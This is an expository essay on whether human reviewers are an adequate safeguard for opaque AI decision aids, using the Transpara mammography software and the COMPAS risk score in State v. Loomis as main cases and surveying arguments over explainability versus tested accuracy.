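# Human review as a safeguard for AI decision systems that cannot explain themselves

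## Opaque decision aids and the people who review them

An opaque decision aid is a computer system that gives a professional an estimate or recommendation, but the professional cannot find out why it gave that answer. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The usual safeguard is for a person, such as a doctor or judge, to weigh the output against everything else in the case and make the decision. International guidance also relies on this safeguard. *Ethical–Regulatory Guidelines for AI in Palliative Care Rehabilitation* (Oliveira, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine documents from international and European bodies and found human oversight and clinical responsibility among the recurring themes.

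A reviewer is the person with the power to accept, change or reject an output. How much protection a reviewer offers depends partly on what they can see.

### What a radiologist and a judge see

Since March 2024, radiologists at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore have read screening mammograms with Transpara, a commercial program. As Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) describe in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, the software circles suspicious soft tissue, marks suspicious calcium deposits with a diamond, and scores the whole examination from 1 to 98. Scores up to 42 count as low risk, 43 to 74 as intermediate, and 75 or more as elevated. The radiologist also sees the X-rays and alone decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The screen does not show which features of the circled tissue raised the score, or why the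 score is 78 rather than 60.

A judge in Wisconsin may find a COMPAS report attached to the file before sentencing. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk score, a number that estimates how likely a person is to commit a new offence. According to the court opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), which FindLaw reproduces, the report in that case showed the judge three bars, on a scale from one to ten, for the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime and of a violent one. It also listed 21 questions with their answers, such as the number of earlier arrests (12). The company that sells COMPAS treats how it calculates the scores from the answers as a trade secret. An expert for the defence testified that the court did not know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The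 state's supreme court still let judges consider the scores, within limits.

Scores like these are easy to misread as probabilities. COMPAS ranks a person against a reference group, so a score of eight means that roughly 70% of that group scored lower, not that the person has an 80% chance of reoffending. Transpara's score has a ten-point version that works similarly. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* of the software, it is calibrated to put about 10% of all examinations at each point. Fewer than 1% of the women screened at Johns Hopkins had cancer, so in a similar population the great majority of women with the top score would not have cancer.

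### Complexity and secrecy

A system can be opaque because it is too complicated to follow or because someone keeps its workings secret. The common term "black box" covers both cases, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines it this way.

Transpara is opaque mainly because it is complex. It is a deep neural network, a program that passes an image through many layers of arithmetic whose settings come from training on past cases. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the developers trained one version on more than 200,000 mammograms, over 10,000 of them with biopsy-confirmed cancers. No engineer wrote the rule that turns a pattern of pixels into a score of 78. One could print out every step of the calculation, but a full description of such a system may be too unwieldy for any human to understand, as Blackman and Veerapen (2025) point out in *On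 the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*.

*Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* (Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish experiment in which researchers X-rayed an artificial breast containing a lump that radiologists considered highly suspicious. They took five images at ordinary clinical settings, changing nothing between exposures, and the software, Transpara, scored the lump anywhere from 33 to 56. The researchers could not explain the spread by looking at the images. A radiologist who sees a single score of 35 cannot tell that the next exposure might have produced a 55. The details of Transpara's training data are proprietary, and so is the table that converts the score of the most suspicious region into a score for the examination.

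COMPAS is a different sort of object. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), developed it in the 1990s out of criminological research. Staff fill in a questionnaire of 137 items from the defendant's file and an interview. The software groups answers into subscales, such as "history of violence", then multiplies each subscale by a weight and adds up the results. The company's guide for practitioners prints the formula for the violence score, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) reproduce in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. In slightly tidied form it reads:

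violence score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The company publishes the terms but not their weights, w₁ to w₅. Severson (2026) describes the weights as still proprietary in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft report on a jail in New Mexico. A final step converts the sum into a ranking from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 usually counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

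Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to recover part of the COMPAS formula from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. They reasoned that only the two age terms can lower a score. People whose first arrest is the current one and who have no other risk factors should therefore have the lowest score for their age, because all their remaining terms should be zero. On a plot of everyone's raw score against age, the bottom edge of the points would then show what age contributes. Under the printed formula that edge would be a straight line, but it was bent. For the score that covers any new crime, each extra year of age took off about 0.056 points up to the age of 33, 0.032 points from there to 50, and 0.021 points after that. COMPAS therefore seems to be a sum of separate terms, as its maker describes it, but with a curved age term that the guide does not mention. They had no data for some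 of the subscales and could not confirm their conjecture, since only the company can check it.

Northpointe replied that the formula in the guide was an informal description. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) took this to mean that COMPAS is a logistic regression with a few transformed factors. Logistic regression is a standard method that adds up weighted factors and converts the sum into a probability. Rudin and colleagues also conceded that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 items. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) also read attempts to reconstruct COMPAS as evidence that it is close to a linear additive model. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a linear formula with only two inputs predicted nearly as well as COMPAS,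 although similar accuracy does not prove that the two calculate in the same way.

COMPAS, the best-known "black box" in the courts, is probably simple enough for a statistician to read in an afternoon, if the company allowed it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk tools in criminal justice are old-fashioned statistical models, and could identify only one application of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. This matters for remedies because a court order or a change in purchasing rules could end the secrecy of COMPAS, whereas publishing every number inside a mammography network would barely help the radiologist understand it. Disclosure also helps only readers with the right training, which is why Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* lists technical illiteracy as a form of opacity alongside secrecy and the nature of machine learning itself.

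### Reasons and error rates

Here, an explanation is information about why a system gave a particular output. It can arise in two quite different ways.

An interpretable model's calculation is simple enough for a person to follow directly, so the model serves as its own explanation. Rudin and colleagues give a small example that predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They use it to show that a reader can see what the rule does and object to it, not to recommend the rule.

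A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied afterwards to a system that remains opaque. Blackman and Veerapen's prototypical example is the heat map, a colour overlay on a scan that marks the areas that most influenced the output. The heat map does not show what the system found in those areas, and because a separate method produces it, it can also misrepresent the system. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, sees a chasm between explaining opaque models and using interpretable ones, and argues for interpretable models wherever the stakes are high.

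Reviewers can know how often a system's outputs are right without knowing why it gave them. They can learn this from validation, which means running the system on cases whose true outcome is known and counting its errors. Ambinder and colleagues did this for 24,427 mammograms. Among women without earlier breast surgery or a biopsy clip (a tiny metal marker left in the tissue), 595 examinations received an elevated score, and cancer was present in 81 of them (13.6%). The figure was 5.5% among women with earlier surgery and 4.9% among women with a clip. A radiologist who knows these figures can sensibly give less weight to an elevated score in a woman who has had breast surgery, even without knowing how the network works.

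A single accuracy figure can mislead, however. In the group without surgery or a clip, 92% of the cancers were in examinations that the software had scored as intermediate or elevated, but it also gave such scores to 36% of the women without cancer. For risk scores in court, researchers mostly report the "area under the curve" (AUC). This is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffended above a randomly chosen person who did not; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, that found values between 0.64 and 0.73.

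A reviewer can know how a tool calculates its scores without knowing how well they predict outcomes, and vice versa. If Northpointe had given its weights to the judge in the Loomis case, the judge would still not have known how well the scores predicted crime in Wisconsin, because nobody had yet completed a validation study there.

### Advice, decisions and the loop

A person using a decision aid weighs its output with other evidence before deciding, whereas the output of an automated decision system takes effect without a human decision. Blackman and Veerapen complain that many arguments for mandatory explanations conflate the two, as if a doctor's opaque tool were treating the patient without the doctor.

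Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express in symbols what the human is meant to add. The tool's prediction is f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is what the judge notices that isn't in any database, such as an expression of remorse, and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's irrelevant mannerisms. The judge improves on the tool when the information in U outweighs the error from ε. Researchers use the term complementarity for cases where human and machine together do better than either alone.

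A person can oversee an AI system in several ways. Take software that looks for bleeding in head scans, an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). If no finding counts until a radiologist has approved, changed or rejected it, the radiologist is in the loop. If the software moves suspected bleeds to the front of the queue while a radiologist watches and can step in, the radiologist is on the loop. A safety officer who never looks at individual scans, but follows the error rates from month to month and can have the tool retrained or switched off, is over the loop. Some writers use "over the loop" differently, for a supervisor who can take control in mid-task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* instead uses the term "real-time oversight" when a person can correct single outputs before they do harm, and "systemic oversight" when a person watches the system's behaviour across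 many cases and adjusts it.

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the tool's output. At the New Mexico jail, COMPAS recommends a security level for each inmate, and staff may override it for any of 14 approved reasons. Severson found that they did so in about 4.8% of cases. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases. Neither percentage measures how often the staff were right. A low rate may mean that the tool is good or that staff are not checking its output.

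The second possibility is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead a radiologist to order a biopsy because of a false alarm, or to overlook a visible tumour because the software didn't mark it. Researchers have to test for the bias with outputs they know to be wrong, because agreeing with a correct output is not evidence of it. Reviewers can also make the opposite error and reject a correct output.

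### Four views of the safeguard

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Four positions stand out across medicine and law.

*An expert who uses AI as an aid does not need its reasons.* Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and judges weigh opinions whose reasoning they cannot examine. But the expert must have other evidence and be able to give reasons for the final decision.

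Tested accuracy justifies relying on a system, and a plausible explanation of its inner workings adds little. If a demand for explanations leads a hospital to choose a less accurate system, patients get worse care.

A reviewer needs to know the reasons for a score, because error rates describe groups and the reviewer is deciding about one person. A reviewer who cannot see what went into the score cannot tell whether it rests on a mistake, or whether it already includes the fact they are about to add.

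*Individual reviewers cannot be the main safeguard.* Busy people miss machine errors, with or without explanations, and a nominal right to override the system may leave them with the blame but little real control. The institutions that choose, test and monitor the system have to provide most of the protection.

Much of this dispute is factual. The first view is right only if experts notice wrong outputs often enough to matter, and those who hold the fourth view deny that they do. Defenders of tested accuracy have to assume that error rates measured in one hospital or county hold in the next. Those who ask for reasons must show that reviewers with explanations catch more errors than reviewers without them. No experiment could settle other parts of the dispute, above all whether a court owes a defendant an explanation of a score that is, as far as anyone can measure, accurate.

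## The view that an expert using AI as an aid does not need its reasons

A doctor who consults an opaque system usually has plenty of other evidence, such as the patient's account, a physical examination, blood tests and earlier scans. Some writers, including Blackman and Veerapen, conclude that the doctor does not need the system's reasons, because the doctor can still form an opinion, justify it and defend it against objections. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned similarly about sentencing in the Loomis case, although it gave the machine's output a much smaller role.

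### The argument in medicine

In May 2024, Blackman and Veerapen searched six databases covering medicine, technology and philosophy. They kept only peer-reviewed work that argued a case about explanations, which left 34 publications, and counted each as a vote for or against requiring explanations. They based their finding that the field has neither a consensus nor a trend on the running total of those votes. Two authors repeatedly appeared as leading figures. Alex John London puts accuracy first, while Luciano Floridi wants to add explicability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics (autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice).

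Blackman and Veerapen's own argument begins with who makes the decision. If an opaque system decides alone, the patient has nobody to question. They accept that this is wrong, and they read European fundamental rights as ruling it out. They object to applying the same verdict to a system that a doctor only consults, and to arguing as if the doctor had consulted nothing else. For instance, a hospital that uses an opaque score to help allocate a scarce treatment can still tell patients how its staff reached their decision and hear an appeal.

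Good practice requires doctors to appraise evidence critically before applying it to a patient, and critics say that nobody can appraise an output that comes without reasons. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can appraise how the developers built and tested the system, much as they would appraise a drug trial. One critic they quote would not prescribe a drug to a patient whose age or ethnicity was barely represented in the trials. A doctor can make the same check on an opaque system by comparing the patient with the people in its training data, but only if the developer discloses who those people were. Transpara's developer does not disclose the details of its training data.

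Blackman and Veerapen then consider a system that recommends a treatment. If the doctor has other knowledge to compare with the recommendation, an explanation might help, but the doctor can draw up a plan and explain it to the patient without one. If the doctor has no other knowledge, they cannot tell whether the explanation is sound, and would be trusting the system's track record anyway. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that neither doctor strictly needs the explanation. This leaves out the common case of a doctor who cannot judge the recommendation but can judge the reasons for it. A radiologist may be unable to say whether a faint shadow is a cancer, yet know enough to dismiss a flag that turned out to depend on a label printed on the film.

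Critics also object that an opaque system leaves doctors legally liable for advice they cannot question. Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, add that a doctor whose diagnosis contradicts the machine's has no rational way to settle the disagreement. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a court judges whether the doctor's decision process was reasonable, and that a good process can still lead to a bad outcome. They also argue that consulting a system does not mean agreeing with it, and that doctors have a duty to be critical of its output with or without an explanation.

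Doctors may not be able to fulfil that duty. Blackman and Veerapen cite a finding that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. They use it to question the value of explanations, since clinicians who see explanations may still miss errors. But the finding also counts against their own position, which relies on clinicians to notice when an unexplained output is wrong.

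Proponents of this view also argue mathematically that requiring explanations can reduce performance. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable one can equal the best algorithm overall but never beat it. This is true, but it does not show that the requirement reduces performance for any system a hospital could buy.

### Guidelines, unexplained illness and MRI

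Much of the argument's appeal comes from comparisons with ordinary medicine. Doctors follow clinical guidelines even though about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence. Blackman and Veerapen call guidelines black boxes too, and point out that doctors remain free to depart from them. The comparison holds only partly, because a guideline committee can publish its reasoning, and cardiology guidelines grade the evidence behind each recommendation, so a doctor can see which ones are mostly opinion.

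Two other comparisons concern diagnosis. An idiopathic illness has no known cause, and by one estimate up to two-thirds of patients have at least one symptom that nobody can explain biologically. In a diagnosis by exclusion, the doctor rules out every alternative but has no test to confirm the one that remains. Patients consent to treatment based on both kinds of diagnosis. Blackman and Veerapen found no literature that treats this as a problem for informed consent, and they suspect that critics hold AI to a double standard.

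The argument is strong on consent, since patients evidently can agree to treatment without knowing the mechanism of their disease. The comparison between unexplained illness and unexplained AI output is weaker on whether doctors can judge the evidence. A doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list the alternatives and the test that ruled out each one, so they know why they reached the diagnosis even if they don't know what caused the illness. A doctor given an unexplained AI flag may know how often such flags have been right, but doesn't know what the flag is evidence of.

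Other defenders of opaque AI compare it with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which most doctors use without understanding the scanner. Blackman and Veerapen reject this comparison because the radiologists who interpret the images do understand the physics, even if the doctors who read their reports do not. A radiologist can therefore recognise a false feature that the scanner has produced, whereas nobody in the hospital understands a deep neural network in that way. This objection slightly weakens their own position, because it matters only if someone's understanding of the machine makes its use safer.

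Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, make a related case, mainly about the military. In their example, an opaque security system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. An operator checks the video, sees no weapon and prevents any harm. An autonomous weapon running the same software could fire before anyone looked. They conclude that opacity is most dangerous when combined with autonomy, and that people with trained judgement can offset much of the risk. They concede that a person in the loop may be too slow, too poorly informed or too ready to trust the machine. Their operator has an easy task, because the video shows fairly clearly whether someone is holding a gun. Doctors more often have to combine several pieces of uncertain evidence.

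### A worked example

Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients have a disease. An AI system flags 90% of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). The likelihood ratio measures how strong a result is as evidence. It is the share of patients with the disease who get that result, divided by the share of patients without it who do. For a flag, the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9.

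The doctor then examines a flagged patient and finds nothing abnormal. Say that 16% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones have a normal examination, so its likelihood ratio is 0.16 ÷ 0.80 = 0.2. To combine the evidence, the doctor turns the starting probability into odds and multiplies by each ratio:

- before any test: 5 to 95, or 1/19
- after the flag: 1/19 × 9 = 9/19, a probability of 32%
- after the normal examination: 9/19 × 0.2 = 1.8/19, a probability of 9%

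The same calculation in patients, starting with 10,000 of them:

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Flagged by the AI | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| Flagged, then normal on examination | 72 | 760 | 9% |

The doctor never needed to know why the system raised the flag. The example is also a reply to Herrmann and his co-authors, because the doctor could work out what to believe even though the flag and the examination disagreed. Taking both into account, the patient's risk is 9%, still nearly twice what it was at the start, so the doctor may reasonably order another test.

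The calculation depends on the error rates being right for this patient. Suppose the clinic uses an older scanner, on which the system catches only 50% of cases while its specificity stays at 90%. A doctor who trusts the published figures will think an unflagged patient's risk is 0.6% when it is 2.8%. One critic in Blackman and Veerapen's review describes a real failure of this sort. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because the lighting was poor. Comparing the patients' ages and ethnicities with the training data would not have revealed the problem. Blackman and Veerapen reply that the remedy for such failures is openness about how a system was developed and tested, and that a system can give a plausible explanation and still be wrong.

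The flag and the examination must also err independently. Among healthy patients, a false alarm from one must not make a false alarm from the other more likely, and the same goes for missed cases among ill patients. Suppose a harmless kind of lump tends to cause false alarms in both the software and the doctor's examination, so that 60% of the healthy patients whom the AI flags also have an abnormal examination, instead of the usual 20%. When both sources raise the alarm, a doctor who assumes independence will put the chance of disease at 67%, but the true figure is 40%. When the examination is normal after a flag, the doctor will put the chance at 9%, but the true figure is 16%.

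Published error rates for each source alone would not reveal this overlap. A study that recorded both results for the same patients would reveal it without explaining any of the software's outputs. Where no such study exists, an explanation could help, because it might show that the software was reacting to the same lump the doctor had felt.

### State v. Loomis

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in the shooting, but Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", which allows a Wisconsin judge to consider them at sentencing.

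The background report for the sentencing hearing included Loomis's COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales. It cautioned that such scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's later *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, the trial judge, Scott Horne, went through Loomis's criminal record, sporadic work history, treatment needs and the gravity of the crime. He then told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including on supervision, and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". Loomis received six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

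Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of the score had violated due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. He claimed that he could not check the score's accuracy because the formula was secret, that using the score meant judging him as a member of a group and not as an individual, and that the score took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three claims in July 2016.

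Loomis based his accuracy argument on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a confidential report that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin court found the comparison imperfect. Loomis could not inspect the calculation, but he had seen the same scores as the judge and could argue that other facts showed they were wrong. He could also check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal record, which the scores are largely based on, according to the maker's guide. The court noted that a New York study had found the recidivism scale satisfactory, though Wisconsin had not completed its own.

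The court agreed that COMPAS describes groups, and that a sentence might violate due process if the score were "the determinative factor". But as one factor among several, the score gave the judge fuller information, and the judge remained free to disagree with it. The court expected judges to disagree where the score did not fit the person, just as corrections staff override scores that do not fit the rest of the file.

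The claim about sex shows how little anyone in the courtroom knew about the software. Loomis said COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each person with others of the same sex. Neither side could prove its point because the formula was secret. The court held that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate, because men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

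Although Loomis lost, the court restricted how judges may use the scores. A score may help a judge decide whether a low-risk offender can avoid prison, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to set. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in the decision about supervision. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. These rules are hard to apply together, since for many defendants the alternative to supervision in the community is prison. Judge Horne had cited the risk tools when he ruled out probation.

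The court also required a written notice in every sentencing report that includes a COMPAS score. It must warn the judge that:

- the maker treats the way it weighs factors and calculates scores as secret;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk;
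- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change;
- the corrections department was the intended user, for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not the sentencing judge.

Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it, which she took to mean depending on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to set out the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. She reported that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," but her colleagues had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

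### How much weight the score had

The majority found that Judge Horne had given the score "little or no weight", relying mainly on his statement, at a hearing after Loomis had challenged the sentence, that he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. He may well have been right, since Loomis had a long record that included new arrests while on probation, and his lawyer conceded that he would not have contested the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score.

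But a judge who has seen a score cannot sentence the same person again without having seen it. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), points to anchoring, the tendency to let an available figure pull later judgements towards it, however weak the figure is. A judge could lengthen a sentence because of a high score without realising it. Judge Horne's statement is good evidence of what he believed about his reasoning, but it cannot show how the score affected that reasoning.

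Judge Horne described the score as corroboration, which raises the same independence problem as the medical example. The score came largely from Loomis's criminal history, which the judge had already weighed. If a judge counts twelve arrests against a defendant and then treats a high score based on those arrests as separate confirmation, the arrests count twice. A doctor would make the same mistake by reading one AI flag twice and multiplying the odds by nine each time, which would raise the patient's estimated risk from 5% to 81% when the evidence supports only 32%. A judge can still learn from a score how often people with similar records reoffend. But the score adds no new facts about the defendant, and the judge cannot separate what it adds from what it repeats without knowing how the formula uses the record.

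The court's reasoning is therefore a weaker defence of opaque aids than Blackman and Veerapen's. In the worked example, the flag matters because it raises the patient's estimated risk from 5% to 32% and may lead to another test. In *Loomis*, the court excused the secrecy largely because the score had made no difference, which leaves open what should happen when a score does affect the sentence. The court never defined "determinative". If the word means "the only reason", almost no score will qualify. If it means "the reason without which the sentence would have been different", judges may use scores only when the scores do not affect the sentence.

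### What a warning can change

The Harvard comment predicts that the written warnings will not work because they tell judges to be sceptical but not how sceptical to be. For example, the notice mentions that studies "have raised questions" about minority offenders without naming the studies or describing how serious the criticism is. Similarly, a doctor in the worked example who learns that a likelihood ratio of nine may be too high still needs to know whether to use eight or two. The comment adds that most judges lack the training to work out how sceptical to be, and that they face institutional pressure to use the tools. It favours excluding tools with secret methods, or limiting their use until more studies exist. *Algorithmic Injustice*, another law journal article, also holds that the court failed to protect due process.

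Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings in an experiment summarised in Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They showed 878 Americans with jury experience fifty past cases for which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. The court's warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely reoffending was and how confident they felt, but not their decisions about bail. The warnings also did not make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Simpler wording made essentially no difference, and neither did telling participants outright that the machine's accuracy was low.

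When the researchers tried stronger measures, combining striking graphic warnings with feedback and rewards for correct answers, participants followed the machine's advice less often, but they departed from it most when it was closer to the truth. The warnings had made them more distrustful without helping them see which predictions to distrust. The participants were not judges, and bail decisions are simpler than sentencing, so judges in Wisconsin may respond differently. But the court had ordered the warnings without any evidence that they would work.

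### The defenders' reply

On 26 June 2017, the U.S. Supreme Court declined Loomis's request to review the ruling. The state's lawyers had argued in the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) that Loomis faced no secret evidence, because he and the judge received the same report. They wrote that sentencing judges may consider almost any kind of information, and that the federal court had found a violation only where a sentence rested on seriously false information. Loomis had not claimed that his report contained such information. They read *Gardner* as a narrow ruling about the death penalty, and stressed that Judge Horne's other reasons fully supported the sentence.

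A Kansas case gives some support to the point about shared evidence. According to Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing*, a court there placed a man named Walls under a strict form of probation but refused to let him see the details of his assessment on the LSI-R, another risk questionnaire. The Kansas Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing because he could not challenge the accuracy of information he had not seen. Loomis had seen his answers and could have corrected a wrong number of arrests, but he could not show that the formula gave those arrests too much weight. This weakens the state's argument that he had never proved the report false, since the formula's secrecy made part of that proof impossible.

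Lawyers for the federal government also advised against hearing the case. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017), they still accepted that risk scores raise "novel constitutional questions" that might deserve the court's attention in future. They thought *Loomis* was a poor case for settling those questions, partly because Wisconsin had approved the scores only for narrow purposes and partly because the sentence would have been the same without them.

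Defenders also argue that without risk tools, judges would have to rely more on intuition, which worried the Wisconsin court. The Indiana Supreme Court had endorsed such tools in 2010 as a way to weigh factors such as criminal history more effectively. Without COMPAS, Judge Horne would still have had to estimate how likely Loomis was to reoffend, and nobody could have measured the error rate of that estimate. But a judge must give reasons for a sentence, and a defendant can dispute them on appeal. Loomis could dispute his answers to the 21 questions, but not the calculation that turned them into a high score.

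## The view that tested accuracy is what justifies reliance

Writers who put accuracy first think that being able to measure a system's error rate matters more than whether anyone can follow its calculation. A statistician with enough case records can measure how often COMPAS is wrong, which nobody could have done for Judge Horne's own estimate of Loomis.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

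The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case that tested accuracy is what justifies reliance. He begins with how little doctors know about causes. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium to stabilise mood, they are still unsure why it helps. In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, he writes that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". "Associationist" means based on observed patterns rather than known causes.

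London also thinks explanations can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible, but clinical trials showed it was false. He concludes that careful testing often gives firmer knowledge than the theories meant to explain the results.

The history shows that a plausible theory cannot replace a trial. But unlike the surgeons' theory, which was about the body, an explanation of an AI output is about the software. If the explanation shows that a label on the film caused a flag, a radiologist can dismiss the flag without a theory of cancer.

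London's other argument is that a less accurate system would miss more ill patients. Suppose the clinic with 10,000 patients, 500 of them ill, has an opaque system that flags 90% of the ill ones. Replacing it with an interpretable model that flags 85% would raise the number of missed patients from 50 to 75. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the loss. The charge applies only where the simpler model is less accurate, and Rudin, whom Blackman and Veerapen cite, denies that deep learning always predicts better.

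A well-known case seems to count against London. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated people with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Asthmatic patients did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have endangered them. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

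London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under usual treatment, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs treatment. He would restrict each system to the exact task it was tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. This is a good rule, but someone has to notice that the two tasks differ. The researchers in the pneumonia project noticed because a simpler model, trained on the same records, contained a readable rule about asthma.

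### Reliability as a reason for trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the position a theory of knowledge, which they call computational reliabilism. It holds that people have good reason to believe a system's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Hospital staff may trust a chemotherapy dose from an opaque program, for example, because the program is reliable. Four kinds of evidence can establish this:

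- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the real world or a quirk of the model;
- the record of earlier successes and failures with such systems;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations only move the problem, because the algorithm that produces a heat map is opaque too. This argument does not apply to interpretable models, which need no second algorithm to explain them. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency. They say their theory does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a system is reliable. In a footnote they describe COMPAS as "highly accurate". The review of pretrial tools that included COMPAS found AUCs of only 0.64 to 0.73, so anyone who trusts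 a system for its reliability needs to check the actual figures.

Durán and Jongsma want to keep humans in the loop even when a system is reliable, mainly to interpret its results and weigh what matters to the patient. Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both doctors believe the prediction, and its accuracy alone cannot settle which of them is right.

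*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) states the dispute as two rules. Under the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output if the system has passed the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. Under the Explanation View, the clinician is justified only if she also receives a post hoc explanation that lets her understand why the system produced the output. The two rules conflict when a system has passed its tests but comes without explanations.

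Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctor and patient make together. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, a system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. If her doctor can tell her only that the system is very accurate, she has little to discuss. But good test data could supply some of what she lacks, namely information about outcomes, such as how long similar women lived after each treatment. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some other medical decisions.

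*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* defends opaque systems more cautiously. It accepts at least the lower-risk ones, provided they pass rigorous performance tests and a regulator's review. It also points out that researchers have found bias in an opaque system without needing an explanation of its outputs. They can do this by comparing error rates between groups of patients.

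### Use it or drop it

If accuracy justifies reliance, it is unclear why a person should be free to overrule the more accurate source. In *Supervising Automated Decisions*, a chapter in *Money, Power, and AI*, Tatiana Cutts (2023) argues that human discretion cannot repair a faulty tool. She criticises the Wisconsin court for expecting judges to disregard COMPAS scores that did not fit the defendant. In her view, people should not override a tool's predictions if it makes fewer errors than they do and distributes those errors at least as fairly. A tool that does worse should not be used until it has been fixed.

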